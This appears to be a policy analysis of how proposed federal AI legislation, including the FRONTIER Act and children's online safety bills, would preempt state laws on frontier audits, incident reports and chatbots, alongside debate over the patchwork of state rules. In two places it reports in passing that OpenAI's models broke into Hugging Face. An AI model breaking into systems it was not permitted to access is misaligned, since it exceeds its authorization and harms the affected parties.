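Illinois's yearly audit is the clearest target for preemption. The June draft would have replaced it with federal IVO audits for three years. The audit survives the FRONTIER Act if the word "new" in that bill refers to time. If "new" means additional, Illinois could require an audit only where federal law already did, so the company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would not need one. If federal law set only a minimum, Illinois could still require that company's audit, because the federal bill requires none. Under the equivalence rule in Illinois's own law, the state would have to decide whether a federal audit confined to the framework was good enough.

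California's ban on unregistered auditors, which starts in 2029, probably survives the FRONTIER Act, because Section 9(b) blocks only obligations on developers and the ban binds auditors. The ban could still end up covering far fewer audits. It applies to audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and if federal law displaced SB 53, an audit of a frontier framework might no longer count. The ban could also conflict with federal law if California tried to stop a federally licensed IVO from working without state registration. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not prohibit a federally registered patent agent who was not a member of the state bar from preparing patent applications.

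The third-party audits that California requires of chatbot companies look safe from preemption because they concern harm to children rather than catastrophic risk, which puts them outside the blocked area. Even if they fell inside it, the savings clause for minors would protect them. The official summary of the June draft included no clause on minors, but the draft preserved state rules on products already in use. Under that draft, a company might have argued that the risk assessment California requires before a launch regulates development rather than a product already in use.

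From January 1, 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, a rule that clearly falls within a blocked area. The June draft would have replaced it with a federal deadline of 15 days. The FRONTIER Act adopts the 72-hour deadline and covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Even so, a second report to a New York office may count as an additional obligation. Under a federal floor, the state and federal deadlines would be the same, and Trahan's proposal, as reported, does not say what happens to a state rule that is equally strong. Under the July bill, New York's attorney general could still opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

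| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November floor proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: yearly audit of large developers | Displaced for three years | **Unclear:** depends on "new" | Probably stands where stricter; **unclear** who compares |
| California: ban on unregistered auditors | **Unclear:** the ban regulates auditors, not model development | Probably stands, but may cover fewer audits | Probably stands, but may cover fewer audits |
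| California: audits of chatbot operators | Probably stands | Stands | Probably stands; **unclear** until the text appears |
| New York: incident reports within 72 hours | Displaced for three years by a 15-day deadline | **Unclear:** depends on "new" | **Unclear:** the deadlines are the same |

### Preemption in federal children's bills

Because the FRONTIER Act leaves children's protections to the states, a federal children's bill could weaken California's chatbot law more than a frontier bill could. The wording of the children's bills varies widely.

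The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal reintroduced in May 2025, would displace a state law only where the two conflict and would let states give minors greater protection. The House version, introduced that December, would bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to" its provisions. Courts have read those words very broadly in other statutes, including the one governing employee benefit plans. Both bills mainly concern social media, so a stand-alone chatbot may fall outside them, but the House clause could block state rules for a chatbot built into a social network.

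The GUARD Act, which Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. A company could obey both that ban and California's SB 1119, since SB 1119 exempts companies from most of its duties if they bar minors. California's rules would matter mainly for general assistants that the federal ban did not cover.

Blackburn also released a broader draft in March 2026 that combines child protection with rules for frontier developers. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as a way to put the president's executive order into law. A summary from her office says the draft would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*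 (2026), it would also explicitly let states enact greater protections than its own. If both descriptions are right, the draft has the same problem as the FRONTIER Act, because a state audit duty is both a law on catastrophic risk, which the draft would preempt, and a greater protection, which it would allow.

### The White House accord

While Congress debated, the White House sought voluntary agreements with AI companies. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported.

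If the companies keep the promise, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors should check, and may write contracts that are hard to change later.

A voluntary accord cannot preempt a state law, is unlikely to count as an equivalent federal rule under Illinois law, and gives state officials no right to see an audit report. But a company that publicly claimed to have an independent auditor when it did not could face an FTC case for deception. The accord could help the companies, because an auditor who starts work in early 2027 will have a year to learn before the first Illinois audit.

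### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with a few undecided, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote. The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

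The result makes a federal ceiling on state AI laws much less likely. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who becomes the party's fourth-ranking House leader in January, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a federal floor instead. He also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, before it adjourns. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. Axios had reported in June that a Democratic House would probably use its own framework instead of the June draft.

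Democrats cannot enact a floor alone. They need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, which means winning over at least four Republicans, and the president must then sign the bill. A floor would leave stricter state laws in place, while Trump has written that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, or 31 more representatives and 11 more senators than the Democrats have.

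Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would require a compromise between the parties. The election has strengthened the Democrats' bargaining position, but a compromise is still needed. Republicans could offer their votes in exchange for a time limit on stronger state laws, or for preemption confined to the few subjects that federal auditors would cover. Democrats could also wait, since the state laws stay in force if Congress does nothing.

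A comprehensive law in 2027 therefore seems possible but less likely than not. A serious AI incident could change that quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted Lieu to introduce his bill within two days. A narrow bill on emergency powers or incident reports might pass more easily because it could leave out preemption.

Committee chairs are already competing over who will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming chairs oppose one because it would take work from their committees. States may act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets.

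## Should states or Congress set the rules?

Congress has faced this choice before, with aircraft, food labels and car exhaust. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) studied those cases for the Carnegie Endowment and found that Congress usually overrode state laws on new technology for one of three reasons: the laws conflicted, one state was in effect setting policy for the rest, or the subject needed federal expertise. Supporters of a national AI law use all three arguments. Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has not produced a replacement, and that states can experiment, act quickly and protect children as they always have.

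### Conflicting duties and the cost of compliance

Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. At a panel on December 1, 2026, he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. He also warned that states might each define AI products differently, and that smaller services might leave states where compliance was too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

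Complying with separate state rules can be expensive for small companies. Frazier and Thierer (2025) estimate in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a simple change to a start-up's privacy policy can cost $6,000 or more in legal fees. If a dozen states each forced such a change, the bill would reach $72,000.

But rules can differ without conflicting. If one state requires an incident report within 72 hours and another within 15 days, a company that reports within 72 hours obeys both. Age verification rules come closer to conflicting, although a company might be able to comply by checking a document and deleting it immediately. The frontier laws also exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, so the argument about start-ups applies mainly to laws on chatbots and other consumer products.

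### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would bring the federal government $561 billion in extra tax revenue and save it $39 billion on contracts through 2035.

For the contracts, Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He multiplies a CCIA finding that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive by his assumption that preemption would increase adoption by 20 percent, which gives a 3 percent saving. That calculation is correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it and adoption rises by a fifth, only eight more start, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. Wagener also assumes that contractors would pass on the whole saving.

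The tax figure has a more serious flaw, because it credits preemption with all the growth forecast from AI. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. Federal taxes average 17.3 percent of GDP, so he counts that share of the gain, which grows each year, as tax revenue. His calculation implies that AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years if Congress left state laws alone, but his own text claims only that adoption would "likely slow significantly".

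If preemption instead increased AI's contribution by 20 percent, the same boost that Wagener assumes for contractors, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. Wagener gives no evidence for the 20 percent either. If the true figure were 2 percent, the extra tax would be about $11 billion over the decade.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the gain at up to $269 billion. In that paper, Wagener used a different growth forecast, which gave $204 billion in tax revenue, and a higher productivity figure, which gave $65 billion in savings on contracts. The total has since more than doubled because he changed these inputs, neither of which measures the effect of state laws.

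The estimate also omits the cost of a federal regulator and any benefit from the state laws, such as preventing fraud or harm to children. The estimate would be the same whether Congress blocked three frontier laws or every state AI law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech" in a post quoted by CFO Dive (2025). Wagener's post gives a reasonable list of ways state rules could slow the spread of AI, but it does not measure how much they do.

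### Counting the patchwork

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that states were going "in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI-related bills. Hayden (2026) tested the claim in *Patchwork or Consensus* by reviewing 276 state laws for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

Other trackers use different definitions. MultiState, a company that follows legislation for clients, covers anything related to AI in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect private AI companies. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports a count by New York University researchers. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, gives another count in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

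| Count | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 144, of which 28 put duties on private AI developers or deployers |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | 210 | 20 (including some awaiting signature) |
| Hayden | 2023 to 2025 | Not counted | 276, of which 33, in 12 states, regulate developers or deployers |
| Brennen | First half of 2026 | Not counted | 109 |
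| Engine | 2026 sessions | More than 1,500 | Not counted |

The number of bills is a poor guide to what companies must do. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes budget items, study committees and self-driving cars in its count. Nearly half of the 144 laws enacted in 2025 dealt with deepfakes. Even the 28 that bind companies include an Oregon law that bars anything but a human from using a nurse's title.

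The number of laws can mislead in the other direction, because California's SB 53 and the Oregon law each count as one. It is more useful to compare how far laws on the same subject agree.

The three frontier laws agree on most points, and a developer that follows the strictest rule wherever they differ complies with all three. CSIS finds that state bills became more alike as legislators learned from one another and dropped their most disputed provisions, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The remaining burden on developers is mostly duplicate paperwork for three state governments.

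Chatbot laws vary much more. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) tracked 98 bills in 34 states and found three main ways of defining a companion chatbot. California's law defines one by what the product can do, New York's by how it behaves, and the proposed federal GUARD Act by what the company designed or marketed it for. A tutoring app that could hold a friendly conversation but stores no memories and never asks about feelings might be a companion chatbot in California, but probably not in New York, and not under the GUARD Act.

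Chatbot duties also differ by state. A Pennsylvania bill would require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI at the start or every three hours, while a South Carolina bill would require reminders every hour or half hour. Oregon lets users sue for fixed damages. By July 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control had enacted chatbot laws. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age checks. However, Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's, and both take effect on July 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

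Following the strictest rule is also more expensive for a chatbot company, because it changes the product. New York requires AI companions to be off by default for minors, while California allows them with safeguards. A company must either apply New York's default everywhere or build different versions. According to Engine, a new Tennessee law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. A company that trains one model for the whole country cannot comply by making a separate Tennessee version of its app.

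### One state setting rules for the rest

Frazier and Thierer argue that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York "impose their will on the rest of the country". Ohio voters cannot vote out an Illinois legislator, but a company that changes its safety practices to satisfy an Illinois auditor will probably change them everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) also predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies did with European privacy law.

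Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that Congress sometimes restrains a single state, but only when the state's rule is flawed and likely to spread. Their example is a Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food. Experts broadly agreed that such food posed no additional risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that replaced it.

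The Illinois audit meets only part of that test. Other states are considering audits, but there is no comparable agreement among experts that audits are pointless, and the two developers most involved in the debate support them. Courts are also unlikely to strike down most of the disputed state laws if Congress doesn't override them, since LawAI expects most to survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose complaint is the opposite of Frazier and Thierer's, says the June draft would turn the floor set by states into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call).

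### National security and expertise

The case for federal control is strongest on catastrophic risk, because a pathogen made with a model's help would not stop at a state border. The White House's March 2026 framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy and national security implications, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The federal government also has powers that states lack, such as export controls, which it used in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

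Charlie Bullock of LawAI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that no state agency can match the federal government's experience in writing and running complex rules. Without such rules, he expects Illinois's auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He also describes xAI's framework under California's law as barebones, and sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. A federal agency could set minimum standards for frameworks and auditors.

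These are good reasons to create a federal regulator, but they do not by themselves justify blocking state laws. A compliance audit usually needs less of that expertise than a risk evaluation. Federal expertise is also of little use if officials do not want to apply it, and Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn supporters of fast innovation that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say the federal drug and nuclear power agencies have.

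Bullock would accept what he calls "one-to-one preemption", in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replace only state rules on the same subjects. That is a fair trade if the federal rules are already working when the state rules end.

### Congress has not acted

State Representative Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House opposed, says that states stepped in because Congress did not act. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that when Congress displaced state laws in the past, it typically put a federal rule in their place, and learned from writing that rule which state laws it needed to remove. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate, and may displace their laws only through a federal scheme that regulates private companies.

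Leaving an industry alone can also be a deliberate policy. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 reduced federal control of fares and routes and barred states from imposing their own controls. But *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) notes that the act covered a narrow, well-understood subject. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium mostly promised federal AI rules later, but companies would have had less reason to help pass those rules once state laws were blocked.

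The history of car exhaust rules supports this point. Car makers asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania considered setting their own, as California had. According to Bullock, the June draft of the federal AI bill likewise took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. At the December panel, Fiefia and Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be.

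### Experiments, speed and the sponsors' statement

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the record partly supports him. California replaced a failed bill with one that became a model for other states, and Colorado rewrote its AI Act when its own governor worried about the costs. But states need results to learn from these experiments. Colorado repealed the act's main duties before anyone could see whether they reduced discrimination, and no Illinois audit has taken place. If companies apply one state's rule everywhere, researchers will also have no unaffected states for comparison.

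Speed is a better argument for state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of a proposed three-year block on them. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asks for a "limited period" of preemption. In November 2025, Bullock had already noted that ChatGPT did not exist three years earlier, and suggested that a two-year block might be short enough for narrow categories of law. California replaced much of its first chatbot law within a year, but no state has yet changed the 10^26 compute threshold, even though many of the strongest models now fall below it.

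Five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws doubt that any government is fast enough. On September 3, 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they asked AI companies to agree on a pace for developing stronger models. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) proposed a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify and that would last until safety research had overtaken work on capabilities. The sponsors did not want it to replace state, federal or international action.

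The statement weakens the claim that state laws can keep up, but it doesn't justify waiting for Congress. State law could even help such an agreement work. If a company wrote the agreed limits into its safety framework, California's attorney general could penalise it for breaking them, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would check whether it had kept to them. However, an agreement among competitors to slow down might violate federal antitrust law, which Congress could waive but a state could not.

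### Protecting children

States have long had primary responsibility for their residents' health and safety, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to override state law in these areas. Attorneys general from all 50 states have warned Congress that AI has been used to harm children, as the National Consumer Law Center's *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025) notes. Even the White House framework would let states keep their general child-protection laws.

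A teenager in a state without a chatbot law needs protection as much as one in California does. That is a good argument for a federal minimum, but not for a federal ceiling, which would weaken protection in the states that have already acted.

### The middle positions

The objection to a patchwork of state laws is weakest for frontier models, where the case for federal expertise is strongest. That objection is strongest for children's chatbots, which states have the better claim to regulate. It is therefore hard to defend leaving all the rules to either Congress or the states.

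| Position | What companies gain | What states keep | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | The same minimum everywhere | The power to go further | Courts or a federal agency |
| Split by subject | One set of rules on catastrophic risk | Children's safety, deepfakes and fraud | Courts, by deciding which subject a law concerns |
| Mutual recognition | Fewer duplicate duties | The power to refuse recognition | Each state |

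A floor like the one Trahan proposed in November would be especially hard to apply to chatbots. Suppose federal law allowed companion chatbots for 15-year-olds but required strict safeguards, while a state turned them off by default and set few rules once a parent agreed. Compared with the federal rule, the state's would give more protection to children whose parents refused and less to those whose parents agreed.

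Courts could make these comparisons independently, but they are slow, and a company needs an answer before it launches a product. A federal agency would be quicker but may be hostile to state laws. The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator in the Commerce Department, which the president has already told to list "onerous" state laws. Agency decisions can also be unstable, as they have been on car emissions. Congress let only California ask for permission to set stricter limits for new cars. The Trump administration withdrew one permission in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress cancelled several others in 2025.

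Butler's proposal avoids most of these comparisons. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption. A state law would stand unless a company showed that it could not obey both laws, or that the state law obstructed the federal one. Companies would still face some extra duties, but if the federal rules were strong, few states would have a reason to add more.

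Fiefia prefers to split the rules by subject, with the federal government regulating catastrophic risks and the states regulating children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Of the options, this split fits the evidence on the patchwork least well, because it would unify the catastrophic-risk laws, which already agree, and leave the chatbot laws as they are. But it assigns each subject to the government best placed to handle it.

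The boundary between federal and state authority needs to be drawn carefully. The June draft drew it between developing a model and using one, and experts disagreed about what that meant. Bullock considered the draft's preemption sweeping, while Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* called it "extremely narrow". The distinction is hard to apply because a company may train a chatbot not to flatter children, which makes a child-safety rule partly a rule about development. The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it names the subjects on which it blocks state laws, but it might leave Tennessee's felony for training emotional chatbots in force for the whole country.

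States could recognize one another's AI rules without an act of Congress, as they recognize one another's driving licences. California, for example, could accept an incident report written for New York, whose 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days. Section 17 of Illinois's law already lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule. Mutual recognition would suit the frontier laws, which cover the same companies and use the same definitions. It would help little with chatbot laws, because a state that requires companion chatbots to be off by default is unlikely to treat another state's list of banned behaviors as equivalent.

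Congress could also set a national rule and let states enforce it. It did this with nutrition labels, after state leaders worried that distant federal officials would leave consumers unprotected. States may enforce the federal labeling rules but not change them. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let state attorneys general sue under the federal rules, which would matter most if a future administration lost interest in enforcing them.
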